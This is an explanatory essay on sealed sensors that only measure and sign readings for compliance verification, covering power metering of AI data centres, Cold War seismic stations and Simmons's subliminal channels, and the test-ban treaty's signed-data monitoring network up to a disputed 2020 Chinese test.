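# Trusted sensors that only measure and sign, with the analysis done by the verifying party

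## What the sensor does and what is left to others

A signing sensor is a sealed device that measures something, attaches a digital signature to the reading and does nothing else. It suits situations in which one party has to show another that it is keeping a rule, and neither wants to rely on a machine that the other built. The party under check is the host, because the sensor stands on its territory or premises. The party that wants assurance is the verifying party. For a seismic station that records possible nuclear tests, the host is the state on whose soil the station stands and the verifying party is a rival state. For a household electricity meter, the host is the customer and the verifying party is the supplier. Since 2023 researchers have proposed similar devices for AI data centres, so that governments could check each other's compliance with limits on large-scale computing. (Papers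 in that field often call the host the "Prover", a word cryptographers use for the program that produces a proof.)

The main design choice is how much work the sealed device should do. Someone has to work out what a reading means and whether it breaks a rule. A signing sensor only measures and signs, leaving that analysis to the verifying party. Engineers could instead build a device that does the analysis itself and reports only "compliant" or "not compliant".

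*How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of ways to verify AI agreements, estimates that a facility with computing power equal to 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 AI chips draws about 10 megawatts continuously. Suppose an agreement allows such a facility to peak at that level but limits its average draw over any hour to 6 megawatts. A sealed meter on the supply line signs a reading every second, to the nearest kilowatt. Checking the limit then takes only addition, since no 3,600 consecutive readings may sum to more than 21,600,000.

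### Measure, sign, analyse, judge

Measuring turns a current and a voltage into a number. The verifying party may miss violations if the meter reads low, and the host may face a false accusation if it reads high. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) warn in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* that a sensor could also contain hidden functions for espionage or sabotage against the host. An accurate meter may also be on the wrong cable, and cryptography applied later cannot correct that. Baker and colleagues suggest inspections for hidden power lines and unmetered backup generators, with cross-checks against the cooling equipment and the building's heat output. *How to Catch a GPU* treats off-grid generation as a fairly easy way around power monitoring.

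Signing makes any later change to a measurement detectable. A digital signature is a tag that only the holder of a private key can make and that anyone with the matching public key can check. If the meter signs "14:03:07, 6,812 kW" and the host changes the 6 to a 5, the check fails. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes the usual set-up, in which the device creates its own pair of keys, ideally in a dedicated security module, and signs its measurements with the private one. The signed message should include the time, since otherwise the host could drop an unfavorable reading or replay readings from a night of low consumption last month. The private key should exist only inside the device. A host that extracted it could fabricate a year of low readings, and a verifying party with a copy could fabricate evidence of a violation.

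In the example, the analysis is addition, but in practice it may be much harder. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) recorded the power draw of a single Nvidia H200 chip ten million times a second, in 930 traces of five seconds each. They trained a classifier to separate AI training from inference (the running of a finished model) and from non-AI work. It was right 97% of the time on models that were not in its training data. Its errors could lead the verifying party to suspect a host that was only serving customers, or to overlook a training run. A malicious analysis program could do more harm than one that misclassifies, because it has access to the raw data (the measurements before any classification or judgement) and can leak them if it can also send messages.

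Judging means applying the rule and deciding what follows. Errors here can hurt either party too, but how to weigh them is partly a matter of policy. Baker and colleagues discuss a scheme in which the verifying party estimates how much computing a host could have done and asks the host to account for it. To keep a cheating host from hiding computation, the estimate assumes very efficient use of the chips. An honest host with less efficient software may then be unable to account for the full estimate. How much of that risk the host should carry is a question for negotiators and doesn't belong in the sensor's firmware.

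Only the first two steps, measuring and signing, have to happen at the sensor, because anyone who handles the reading before it is signed can alter it undetected. Once signed, it can travel over the host's own network and be stored on the host's own disks, because any change would make the signature check fail.

### Why the seal should hold so little

The trusted base is all the hardware and software that must work correctly for a party's assurance to hold. The US standards agency's glossary entry, NIST's *trusted computing base (TCB)*, defines the computer-security version as all the protection mechanisms that together enforce a security policy. TechTarget's *trusted computing base (TCB)* points out that "trusted" means that security depends on the component, not that the component is secure. For the verifying party in the example, the trusted base includes the meter's current sensor, clock,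 signing chip, small program and casing, as well as the computer that party uses to check the signatures. The verifying party can buy that computer from a supplier of its choice, but the meter is a harder problem because it stands on the host's premises and both parties have to accept it.

Moving the analysis into the meter makes this hard part bigger, most obviously because it adds code. An adding routine is short, but a classifier needs software libraries and probably an operating system. Baker and colleagues note that Linux has millions of lines of code and that researchers found over 1,000 vulnerabilities in it in recent years, despite decades of scrutiny. Stripped-down alternatives have tens of thousands of lines, which is still a lot to audit for a device whose basic job is to report a number, though one security expert they interviewed thought such software suitable for high-stakes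 use after extensive auditing.

More code means more updates, and whoever can install an update can change what the device does. An untrusted designer with the usual authority to sign new firmware can therefore still change the device after both sides have inspected the hardware. But refusing all updates leaves known flaws in place.

Analysis on the device may also require secrets. A verifying party might not want the host to study the patterns its detector looks for, so it would have to hide them inside a box on the host's premises, and the host would have to accept a box whose contents it may not read. Even without secrets, a device that does the analysis needs more inputs. Danezis (2016), in *Privacy technology options for smart metering*, compares ways of charging households different rates at different hours. If the meter works out the bill, it needs the customer's current tariff, and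 the full meter has to be trusted to compute correctly. If a small core only certifies readings, the tariff can stay outside the core, which is then cheap to certify and secure.

Finally, a larger chip offers more places for a backdoor. *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Ilhan, Withers and colleagues, 2026) surveys the available defences against tampering in chip design and production and finds that no single technique gives sufficient protection. One defence is to scan a chip layer by layer under an electron microscope, but this destroys the sample, and modern chips have up to 100 layers and features a few nanometres across. Baker and colleagues therefore want the devices that collect data to be as simple as possible, open-source and identical for all parties. They expect fully scanning the chip and disclosing its design to be more difficult for chips that analyse data on site.

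One argument for doing the analysis inside the device is that the raw data can stay there too. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes hardware that automatically condenses detailed records of a chip's work into the few claims the verifying party cares about, with sharing the records for outside analysis as a less private fallback. Warhead inspectors have long faced the same problem and have tried to solve it with information barriers, which are trusted devices that analyse secret measurements internally and show only an agreed result. A sensor that only measures and signs has to protect the host's secrets by some other means.

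### What analysis outside the seal makes possible

Once the readings are signed, each side can run the analysis on its own computer and doesn't have to trust the other's. Danezis, Rial and colleagues (2011), in *Security and Privacy for 21st Century Metrology*, a presentation on smart meters, treat it as a basic requirement that checking a reading should need no secrets, so that every party can do it. Their ideal trusted base is the certified measuring unit alone.

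Suppose the host calculates that the cluster stayed under the limit, but the verifying party finds a breach at four in the morning. They first check the signatures, which shows whether both used genuine readings. Then they compare their programs. If the data and program are identical, one of the computers is faulty, and running the program on a third will show which. They can do all this without opening the meter, but the program must always give the same output for the same input. Sums of whole numbers do, but the outputs of neural networks can differ in the last digits from one type of chip to another, so the parties would have to agree on the details of the arithmetic in advance. They could still disagree about whether 6 megawatts was a sensible limit, which rerunning the program cannot settle.

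Methods of analysis can improve without any change to the meter, which matters because hosts can adapt. Gargiulo and Kulp tried four ways of disguising training as inference, recorded 680 more traces, and hardened their detector by training it on examples of evasion. When tested each time on a strategy left out of its training, the detector caught at least 99% of cases for three of the four. The weaker result on the fourth is a good reason not to build this year's detector into a device meant to last ten years. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) instead uses an algorithm that tracks the drifting rhythm of a training run in readings from a meter outside the chips, and estimates what it would cost an operator to defeat that algorithm. A verifying party with an archive of signed readings could apply both detectors, and later ones, to data from years ago. The archive can be small,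 since one reading per second, at 80 bytes each including the signature, takes up about 2.5 gigabytes a year.

The sensor limits what later methods can find. In Gargiulo and Kulp's recordings, most of the informative detail lay in fluctuations of up to about 20,000 cycles per second, far too fast for a meter that takes one reading a second to capture. The parties can choose the analysis later, but they have to choose which quantity to measure and the sampling rate before they seal the sensor.

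### Hashes and commitments

The host may refuse to hand over every reading. The alternative is to hand over something that commits to the readings without revealing them.

A hash function turns data of any length into a short value, commonly 256 bits. Two people with copies of a long book can check that the copies match by comparing hashes over the telephone, because a difference of one comma changes the hash. Nobody can feasibly recover the book from its hash or construct a second book with the same hash.

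A commitment is a short value that fixes data without showing them and that its maker can later open. It works like a sealed bid handed to an auctioneer, which nobody can read and the bidder can no longer change. A hash of a power reading fails as a commitment because it doesn't keep the reading hidden. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) explains the problem for short AI outputs. When few inputs are possible, an opponent can hash them all and look for the match. The meter in the example has about 10,000 possible readings. At 200 trillion hashes a second, a figure the paper takes from Bitcoin-mining chips, an opponent could try them all in less than a billionth of a second.

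The remedy is to hash the reading together with a long random number. With 128 random bits, the same chip would need tens of quadrillions of years to try every possible random number for a single candidate reading. The host receives the reading and the random number, and the verifying party receives only the signed hash. The host must be sure that the verifying party cannot predict the random numbers, and could contribute some of the randomness itself.

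### Three arrangements

In arrangement (a) the verifying party reads the raw data. The meter's signed readings go to both sides, and the verifying party checks the signatures, looks for missing seconds and adds up each run of 3,600 readings. The only cryptography needed is the signature, and the only equipment both sides must trust is the meter. The host can read everything that leaves its site, which makes hidden messages harder to send. But the verifying party learns far more than whether the average stayed below 6 megawatts. Even one reading a second would show when the cluster was busy, when a large job began and how often it was interrupted. A company might regard that as a trade secret, and a military operator would almost certainly want to keep it secret.

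Arrangement (b) replaces the readings with signed commitments, 86,400 a day. The host keeps the readings and random numbers and runs a program that produces a zero-knowledge proof, which establishes a statement about hidden data and reveals nothing else about them. The host uses it to prove that it has readings and random numbers matching every signed commitment, and that no 3,600 consecutive readings sum to more than 21,600,000. The verifying party runs a proof checker on its own computer. The host may use any hardware and software, because a sound proof system gives even a dishonest host only a negligible chance of getting a false statement accepted. Danezis describes a similar scheme for households, in which customers prove that their consumption stayed below a threshold at set times.

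The difficulty with (b) is producing the proof. Sums and comparisons are relatively easy to prove, but a neural network's classification of the same readings is much harder. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) favours cryptographic proofs because they do not require trusting hardware, and identifies the work needed to produce them as the problem to solve.

Arrangement (c) starts from the same signed commitments but uses ordinary computation. The verifying party picks some of the commitments, and the host brings the matching readings and random numbers to a facility that both sides control. Computers there recompute the hashes, which exposes any substituted data, then run the analysis and release only the agreed answer. In the version Baker and colleagues call a trusted cluster, the verifying party supplies and secures the computers, while the host supervises their use and restricts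 what information leaves. Cankaya and colleagues plan for a facility of this kind to work with their network taps, which fingerprint the traffic passing through a cable.

Each side must again rely on a complicated computer that handles sensitive data, which the small sensor was supposed to avoid. This is still better than putting the analysis inside every meter, because a few facilities can serve many sensors, both parties can guard the facilities, and engineers can replace the computers without touching the seals.

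Sampling keeps the work in (c) manageable. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that if a fraction *p* of the records is false, *k* random checks find at least one false record with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. With 3,200 checks, the verifying party has a 96% chance of catching a host that falsifies one record in a thousand, however many records there are in total. Sampling can miss rare violations when few records can be checked. Suppose the analysis is so demanding that the facility can examine only a hundred hours of the meter's record each year, and the host exceeds the limit in ten of the year's 8,760 hours. The facility then has about an 11% chance of catching it. Whether that is enough depends on how much harm a host could do in ten hours.

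## Seismic stations that both sides could read, 1970s to 1988

The idea of a sealed sensor that both sides can check comes from Cold War plans to place American seismometers inside the Soviet Union. The Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963 left underground nuclear tests legal, and negotiators hoped to ban those too. Seismometers can detect an underground explosion from far away, but a tester can muffle a small one by setting it off in a cavity or in porous ground. According to Sandia National Laboratories' *Verification of Arms Control Treaties* (1989), detecting such tests takes stations 100 to 1,000 kilometres apart, so some would have to be inside a country as large as the Soviet Union. Sandia, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, was responsible for developing the stations.

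The stations had to run unattended. The first model, the National Seismic Station of the late 1970s, drew 150 watts from propane generators, and two 2,000-litre tanks held about a year's fuel. The station did not have to identify which tremors came from bombs. Sandia built the stations, and another laboratory, Lawrence Livermore, developed the methods of analysis. The Defense Department was to interpret the data from a later network at its own centre.

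Keeping the analysis out of the borehole proved useful. One theory predicted that explosions would stand out from earthquakes of similar size at high frequencies. Sandia tested this at Nelson, Nevada, using one explosion and one earthquake, each 180 kilometres away and about 20 kilometres from each other. Contrary to the prediction, only the earthquake rose above the background noise at frequencies over 20 cycles per second. In Scandinavian recordings, explosions and earthquakes looked nearly the same. If engineers had built the theory into the stations, they would have had to dig them up to change it.

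### Two fears about one box

The United States, as the verifying party, feared forgery. Soviet engineers might feed a recording of a quiet day into the transmission while a test was going on. The Soviet Union, as the host, feared that an American box on its soil would send out intelligence along with the seismic readings. (Each country would presumably have been host to the other's stations.)

Encrypting the whole transmission would prevent forgery, but the host could no longer see what was leaving its territory. *The Use of Public Key Cryptography in Communication System Design* (Adleman and Rivest, 1978) describes a proposal in which the host would record the encrypted transmissions and the United States would hand over each month's key at the end of that month. The host could then confirm that the station had sent only seismic data. Officials apparently found a month too long to wait and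 thought more frequent handovers would make the keys too hard to protect.

### A shared key, handed over late

Gustavus Simmons, R. E. D. Stewart and P. A. Stokes at Sandia had found a better compromise in 1972. According to Simmons's *A Natural Taxonomy for Digital Information Authentication Schemes* (1988), the station sends its readings unencrypted and attaches a short authenticator. To compute it, the station encrypts the readings block by block with a secret key, mixing each result into the next block, so that the final value depends on the key and every bit of the readings. The United States has a copy of the key, repeats the calculation and compares the two values. If anyone has changed a reading, they will almost certainly differ. Cryptographers now call this kind of authenticator a message authentication code, and the US Federal Reserve used a cleaner version to protect electronic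 money transfers.

The host could now read the seismic data as they left. But the authenticator still looked like random bits, and the host could not check it without the key. The United States could not hand over the key in advance, because the host could then compute valid authenticators for false readings. If the station attached 64 authenticator bits every second, as many as the Federal Reserve put on a whole message, about 21 megabytes a month would leave the country without the host being able to check them.

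So the key still had to come later. Once the host had it, it could recompute every authenticator and check that they matched. To pass off a secret message as an authenticator, the United States would have to find a key that turned the known readings into exactly the bits it had sent. A host that wanted to forge data would also have to work out a key from known readings and authenticators. Simmons found it ironic that each side's confidence rested on the difficulty of the same problem.

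The wait could be much shorter than a month. If the station used a fresh key for each short block of data, the United States could release each old key after little more than the time of a signal's round trip by satellite. But some delay always remained, and during it the host was at greater risk of being cheated than the verifying party.

The National Seismic Station, as Sandia National Laboratories describes it, used hardware to authenticate its data in one-second blocks, which it left unencrypted so that the host could read them. It held enough keys for several years and changed them automatically. The circuits sat next to the seismometers at the bottom of the borehole, where the signal was hard to reach before it was authenticated. A radiation shield protected the keys against probing, and any attempt to raise the package from the borehole destroyed them.

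### Reading without being able to write

Simmons called the goal "authentication without secrecy", meaning that the host can read every message but cannot forge one. A shared key could only approximate this. Public-key cryptography, which Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman introduced in 1976, could achieve it fully. The equipment in the borehole would write messages with a private key, and everyone could read them with the public key.

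Adleman and Rivest suggest that the seismographs use the scheme they devised with Shamir, now known as RSA. In an example with small numbers, a station sending the reading 8 raises it to the seventh power, divides by 33 and sends the remainder, 2. The number 7 is its secret. Anyone who receives the 2 can recover the 8 by cubing the 2, dividing by 33 and taking the remainder. To pass off a false reading of 9, the host would need a number whose cube leaves a remainder of 9 when divided by 33. It can find one, such as 15, by trial and error. If a number hundreds of digits long replaces the 33, nobody knows a practical way to do this without the secret.

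The host could still send a random number, which would decode to some reading. In Simmons's design, the station therefore encodes its identification number, the date, the time and a message number with the data, and a random number will almost never decode to the right values for these. *The Subliminal Channel and Digital Signatures* (Simmons, 1985) gives an example in which a 64-bit message includes 16 bits whose values the receiver expects, so a forger has one chance in 65,536 per attempt. The parties can make the odds as small as they like by adding more expected bits.

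With this arrangement the host no longer has to trust anyone for a month, or for any time at all, before it can read a message. It can hold each message in a buffer, decode it, and release it only if it contains the agreed data and nothing else. Third countries can also check the messages if they have the public key. Omura's *Novel Applications of Cryptography in Digital Communications* (1990) describes the now usual variant, in which the station leaves the data unchanged and attaches a digital signature to each block. Both states, and perhaps a United Nations site, would receive the signed blocks.

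The package still contained a secret key, however, and it was buried on the host's territory. In *Authentication Without Secrets*, a later Sandia report, Pierson and Robertson (2015) regard this as the weak point of the approach. They argue that keeping even a small secret inside a device is much harder than protecting public information from alteration, especially when a skilled adversary can get at the device. They call such systems brittle because they fail completely once the key is exposed. The verifying party therefore depended heavily on the mechanism that destroyed the key when someone disturbed the package.

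### Hidden bits in a signature

Simmons also found that a station could hide information from the host in its signatures. If a signature scheme allows two valid signatures for the same message, which one the station sends can give one extra bit to a receiver who knows the rule for choosing. The host would miss this bit because either signature passes the check and yields the expected seismic data. Simmons called this a subliminal channel and first thought of it as a way to cheat in treaty verification. By 1984 he had shown that in some signature schemes the hidden message could be as long as the open one, and that, under reasonable conditions, detecting such a channel could be as hard as breaking the cipher.

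A station that signs one message a second and leaks one bit in each could leak 86,400 bits a day, and ten bits are enough to single out one missile silo among a thousand. Simmons (1998), in *The history of subliminal channels*, connects the discovery with a system that the United States was considering in 1978. It would have let the Soviet Union count the Minuteman missiles in a field of 1,000 silos without learning which silos held them. The United States was the host, and the messages needed signatures that it could not forge. If those signatures could also carry locations, the system might reveal which silos held missiles.

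Simmons first published the idea as a puzzle about two prisoners whose letters pass through a warden. Anderson and Petitcolas, in *On The Limits of Steganography* (1998), call this a ruse to interest academics in a problem that was still classified. Simmons's later account of the background may not be fully reliable. Klaus Schmeh, writing on ScienceBlogs in 2018, reports a reader's objection that the SALT II arms agreement did not require any cut in Minuteman missiles, and that Simmons may have been thinking of the MX missile instead. Schmeh adds that Simmons was writing some twenty years after the events, partly from notes he no longer understood. These doubts don't affect the cryptography, which Simmons had published with worked examples in the 1980s.

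A host asked to admit a foreign signing device needs to know how the device makes its signatures, as well as being able to read every message. Above all, it needs to know whether the device can choose among several valid signatures for the same message, because that choice can carry hidden information. A scheme with exactly one valid signature per message would prevent this, but the host would have to verify that the scheme had that property. In Simmons's simplest example, the host believes there is one signing key when there are two.

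### Convincing outsiders

In the public-key design, the United States knew the secret key of its own station. This did no harm as long as the United States only wanted to convince itself. It needed nobody else's agreement, for example, to resume atmospheric testing in 1962 after the Soviet Union had broken a joint moratorium the year before. But if the United States wanted to persuade the United Nations or its allies, the Soviet Union could call an incriminating record an American forgery. The United States could not prove otherwise, because knowing the key allowed it to forge one. Newer devices generate their own keys, but this helps only if the host believes that the builder left no way to copy the key.

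Sandia considered having the host, the verifying party and an arbiter each contribute part of a single key, so that none of them would know the whole. Simmons writes that the logic was sound but that trust in the equipment was the obstacle. The parties would still have needed a machine to use the combined key, and each would have had to worry about who built it.

Simmons's *How to insure that data acquired to verify treaty compliance are trustworthy* (1988) proposed replacing the single signing device with a chain of devices, one built by each party. Each party chooses its own algorithm and key length, keeps its signing key secret, and gives everyone the key for checking its signatures. The data pass through the devices in turn, and each device signs the output of the one before it.

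In a chain of two signing devices, the seismometer produces a record containing the station number (4), date (14 June), message number (5,231) and readings. The American device signs the record, the Soviet device signs the result, and the doubly signed message goes out. Anyone can read the record by removing the Soviet layer with the Soviet checking key, then the American layer with the American one.

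If the Soviet Union tests a bomb and substitutes a record showing no explosion, it can produce the outer layer but not the American layer inside, so the United States rejects the message. If the United States fabricates a record of a Soviet test, it can produce the inner layer, but nobody will accept the message without a valid Soviet signature around it. If the Soviet Union disowns a genuine record, it has to explain why the record carries its signature.

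The Soviet Union could still disown the record in one way, by publishing its secret key and saying that anyone might have signed it. The United States would know the record was genuine, because its own key was safe. But it would now hold both keys, so an outsider could reasonably suspect it of forgery. A third device, supplied by an arbiter such as the United Nations, removes this excuse, because the United States would lack the arbiter's key even if the Soviet key were public.

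Using three devices also limits what two parties can do by conspiring. The Soviet Union and the arbiter cannot deceive the United States, because they cannot make its signature. At worst, the United States would know the truth but be unable to prove it to anyone else, as was already the case with a single device. The United States and the arbiter cannot frame the Soviet Union as long as the Soviets keep their key secret. An undetectable forgery would need the cooperation of every party. All the data stay readable, and to be safe from forgery each party has to trust only the device it supplied.

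In 1996, Sandia's *Authentication of data for monitoring a comprehensive test ban treaty* recommended public-key authentication for the treaty's monitoring network. In 2026, Cankaya and colleagues proposed cross-checked network taps for AI clusters with the similar aim of avoiding any processor that both sides must trust.

Chaining alone does not remove hidden bits. When the United States strips off the Soviet layer, it recovers its own device's signature unchanged, along with any message hidden in it. The host still has to examine the foreign device or insist on a signature scheme that allows only one valid signature for any given data.

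Chaining also does not guarantee that the data arrive. Any device in the chain can stop working, and the Soviet Union could deliberately stop one of its own during a test. The United States would notice the gap but could not tell from the signatures what had caused it. Innocent gaps were common. *Regional Seismic Test Network (RSTN) Operations Final Report* (Harrer, 1989) lists the problems at five unattended stations that ran in the United States and Canada during the 1980s. Lightning knocked out the Tennessee station in June 1984, and it did not work again until April 1985. Cold weather caused generators to fail in northern Canada. A treaty would need rules on how long a station may go without sending data and how soon inspectors may visit it.

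### What the signatures took for granted

In his 1988 paper, Simmons assumes that a suitable system for acquiring the data already exists, and that the only ways to cheat are to forge data, alter them or resend old ones. He therefore also assumes that the seismometer measures correctly.

The Tennessee station, where engineers working in their own country made honest mistakes, shows how much that assumption covers. After the new instruments were installed in April 1985, their orientation seemed wrong, and a survey found that the package was 30 to 40 feet too high in the borehole. In January 1987 engineers reinstalled one of the seismometers at an angle of 73 degrees and learned only later that it should have been 55.6 degrees.

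A hostile host can also muffle an explosion in a cavity, so that the seismometer correctly records a weak tremor, or try to interfere with the instrument itself. Each party can supply its own signing device, but all the devices sign the output of the same seismometer, so the seismometer is the one component every party still has to trust.

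## The test-ban treaty: signed data from stations, judgement by states, 1996 to today

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 prohibits all nuclear explosions, including those underground, and legally separates measurement from judgement. Stations around the world send signed readings to Vienna, where the treaty's organisation, the CTBTO, analyses them and passes them on to the member states. Each state then decides for itself whether somebody has tested a bomb. The treaty has not entered into force, but the CTBTO has built most of the network. In February 2026, the CTBTO (2026) counted 307 certified facilities out of a planned 337.

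### What the treaty leaves to states

The treaty's Protocol, which appears in the U.S. Department of State's *Comprehensive Nuclear Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT)*, provides for 321 stations and 16 laboratories, a total of 337 facilities. Fifty primary seismic stations send data continuously, and 120 auxiliary ones send data on request. Another 60 stations record infrasound (sound too low for people to hear), 11 record sound in the oceans, and 80 sample the air for radioactive particles.

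Under the plans of the 1970s, the United States would have built the stations on Soviet soil. Under Article IV of the treaty, the states responsible for the stations own and operate them (Centre for International Law, *1996 Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty*, 1996). A host must let the CTBTO's staff in to check the equipment. A member with a station on its territory is therefore both a host and a verifying party.

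The data centre runs automatic programs on the raw data, has human analysts review the results, and publishes lists of events with their estimated locations and uncertainties. Paragraph 18 of the Protocol requires it to do this "without prejudice to final judgements with regard to the nature of any event", which remain the responsibility of states. The centre does some classification by applying standard criteria to screen out events that look like earthquakes or other harmless events, and it gives a number for how well each event meets the criteria. If an event stays on the list, that only means the centre could not attribute it to a harmless cause.

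Paragraph 20 gives states access to all the data, raw or processed, so a state that distrusts the official analysis can start again from the recordings. Under paragraph 21, a state can write its own screening criteria and have the centre apply them automatically. It can also have its own software installed at the centre to calculate quantities that the official manual leaves out. The results count as that state's product, not the centre's.

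Software also goes from the centre to the states. Article IV obliges the CTBTO to give any member, on request, the techniques it uses to process and analyse the data, and the Protocol provides for help with setting up a national data centre. Even a state with few seismologists can then repeat the official analysis, and a state with many can do its own instead. A state that can do neither may ask the centre's experts to help identify the source of an event, but all the other members can then see the answer.

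### One reading, from the ground to a capital

When the ground shakes, a seismometer produces a varying voltage, which a digitiser turns into timestamped numbers. Every state that uses the numbers has to trust these two devices, so the CTBTO certifies each station before accepting it into the network. *Certification of U. S. International Monitoring System Stations*, by Herrington, Rembold and colleagues, describes how Sandia prepared American stations for this. Engineers ran a sensor next to a calibrated one and compared the outputs. They fed the digitiser a standard voltage to check its scale and a GPS-synchronised signal to check its clock. Some stations then had to run for at least three months before certification.

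Such tests should catch honest mistakes like the wrongly aligned seismometer in Tennessee. They protect less well against a host that changes the equipment after the inspectors leave. Sandia National Laboratories' *Authentication of Data from the International Monitoring System (IMS)* (2014) describes two precautions against such changes, a locked vault or cabinet and a switch that registers when someone opens it. The station sends the state of the switch to Vienna in the same stream as the seismic data.

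The station divides the stream into short frames, and a security token signs each one. The token is a small device that generates its own private key. States have to trust it to keep that key secret and to sign only what comes from the digitiser. Once signed, a frame can pass through any network, and both the international data centre in Vienna and the national data centres check the signature.

The data centre in Vienna does not use data with a failed signature to detect events. This is sensible, but it lets a host keep its own station's data out of event detection by spoiling the signatures, without forging anything. Sandia's slides therefore pair the signatures with a geophysical check, in which analysts look for sudden changes in a station's background noise and compare its signals with those from other stations.

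A state that relies on the official list of events also has to trust the people and computers in Vienna. Sandia's *Initial CTBT international monitoring system security findings and recommendations* (1996) identified the data centre as a potential single point of failure. It recommended that two people take part in producing each bulletin, that stations keep recent data for a while, and that national centres be able to take over storage and distribution. It added that national centres could produce their own bulletins as long as the data stayed intact. A state that does so no longer has to trust Vienna's analysis, but it still needs the correct public key for every station.

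### Whose key is it?

A host that persuaded everyone to accept its own public key as the station's could sign any data it liked. Someone therefore has to vouch for each key by issuing a certificate, a signed statement that the key belongs to a particular station. The 1996 recommendations advised dividing control over this process among several parties. Craft's *A key management concept for the CTBT International Monitoring System* developed this advice into a full design, borrowing from commercial systems. Sandia's *Data surety demonstrations* (1998) showed signing hardware working both in a new station and as an addition to existing equipment.

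Crawford and Chadwick, in *Experiences of establishing trust in a distributed system*, describe what happened when an organisation put such a system into service. They identify the organisation only as one that monitors the environment for contaminants that cross borders, but it is very probably the CTBTO. The project began in 1999, and the instruments sampled the air and recorded vibrations in the earth and oceans. Some stations sent their data as signed e-mail in the S/MIME format, which Sandia's *Data Authentication Demonstration for Radionuclide Stations* (1999) had tested for the treaty's air-sampling stations.

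The designers wanted to sign the data as close to the source as possible. For continuous streams they reserved 40 bytes in each frame, enough for one signature under DSA, an American standard. Several governments preferred DSA to RSA because RSA keys can also encrypt messages, and they did not want the organisation to be responsible for spreading encryption technology. DSA uses a fresh random number for each signature, which leaves room for hidden bits, a drawback Simmons would have recognised. This matters less when the host runs the station, though the host may still want to know who built the token.

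The designers also considered threshold cryptography, which divides a key among several holders so that a minimum number must cooperate to use it. This would have been too complicated to do at the stations, and no practical version existed for DSA, so they divided the authority among people. A team at the station watches the equipment generate its keys and sends the public key to a management centre in messages that the team members sign. There, a minimum number of authorised officials must approve the certificate before the software issues it. Simmons had proposed a separate signing device for each party to trust, but here each station has only one, and the parties watch one another set it up.

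Some sensors deep underground or on the seabed could not produce a standard certificate request, which includes proof that the device holds the private key matching its public key. People at the site had to copy out the public key and vouch for it themselves. In some places it was impractical to put the signing device at the point of measurement, so the readings travel some distance unsigned, protected only by physical security.

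When Crawford and Chadwick wrote, between a quarter and a third of the sites were sending signed data. Users who understood the system were satisfied that it worked but unhappy about the extra procedures, while those who did not understand it tended to think the burden outweighed the benefit. Checking signatures from so many continuous streams took significant computing. Herrington and colleagues had also found authentication difficult to implement at stations, partly because manufacturers and operators lacked detailed specifications.

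Stations also receive commands, for example to calibrate a sensor or replace a key, and must check who sent them. Crawford and Chadwick admit that a station that cannot look up the latest list of revoked certificates might accept a command from someone who had lost their authority. The designers planned to require more than one person to issue the same command, but had not yet implemented this.

The signature method has since changed. Sandia's 2014 slides already list the elliptic-curve version of DSA, which achieves the same security with much shorter keys. Miljanovic Tamarit (2019), of the CTBTO, reported adding it to the standard station software, with an update to the tokens' software or firmware. According to a CTBTO poster on the work, that software is used at more than 100 monitoring sites and in several national data centres. In April 2026, CTBTO's *Technical Training for PKI Operators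 for IMS Radionuclide and Waveform Stations* was still teaching station operators to generate keys and request certificates. The agenda covers digitisers from three manufacturers, and this variety should limit the damage if one company's product has a flaw.

### Why hosts can let everyone read the data

The treaty network sends out its raw data in readable form, as in arrangement (a), and needs no commitments or zero-knowledge proofs. This works because the host has little to hide in the measurements. A recording of distant earthquakes reveals nothing about the design of a weapon, and researchers use the network's data for tsunami warnings and to study whale migration. Warhead inspectors, by contrast, need measurements that the host cannot show to anyone.

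The network can also tolerate some bad stations because their coverage overlaps. According to Kitov (2026), in *An example of regional seismicity recovery on June 22, 2020*, the completed primary network should have at least three stations within 20 degrees, or about 2,200 kilometres, of any point on the continents. Seismic waves cross borders, so stations in countries that the testing state does not control can also record a bomb test. If that state forged the data from its own station, the data would disagree with the other stations' records.

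North Korea's six nuclear tests between 2006 and 2017 were a good trial of the sensors, and the network detected all of them. Because North Korea announced every test, they showed little about how states reach a judgement.

### A test that China denies

In February 2026 the United States accused China of conducting a secret nuclear test near its Lop Nur site on 22 June 2020. The evidence it published came from the treaty's own network. Al Arabiya's *US reveals new details of alleged Chinese nuclear test* (2026) identifies the station as PS23 in Kazakhstan, about 720 kilometres from the test site. China did not host the sensor, so it had no obvious opportunity to tamper with it.

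The American official Christopher Yeaw put the event's magnitude at 2.75 and saw "very little possibility that it is anything other than an explosion" (Brumfiel, 2026, *U.S. releases new details on alleged secret Chinese nuclear test*). China called the accusation completely groundless. The CTBTO first stated that it had detected nothing consistent with a nuclear test on the day of the alleged test. Eleven days later it reported two very small events 12 seconds apart, far below the roughly 500 tonnes of TNT at which it can identify a test, and declined to name a cause. Osugi (2026), in *Allegations of a Chinese Nuclear Test*, finds it unclear why the second statement mentioned events that the first had left out. But the two statements are compatible, because a station can record a tremor that is too weak to identify.

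This is a case of people reading the same data differently, though China has offered more of a denial than a rival analysis. The dispute is about what the recording means, which a signature cannot help resolve. China's published replies do not call the recording a forgery.

The Norwegian seismological foundation NORSAR examined the signal independently and found that the compressional waves were strong compared with the shear waves, as they can be in an explosion (Liang 2026, *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations*). But earthquakes can produce the same pattern, especially when only one good station has recorded them, and NORSAR could neither confirm nor refute the accusation.

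Rombach (2026), in *China's Secret Nuclear Tests*, calls the evidence inconclusive but leans towards a nuclear explosion. On this reading, the first signal was a bomb exploding in an underground cavern and the second was the cavern collapsing. The signal corresponds to about 10 tonnes of TNT. A cavern in hard rock can reduce the apparent size of an explosion by a factor of 20 to 40, so the true size would be 200 to 400 tonnes, more than the chemical explosions in permitted weapons experiments. But this calculation assumes that a cavern muffled the explosion. Without one, the explosion would have been only about 10 tonnes, and a small earthquake could also explain the signal.

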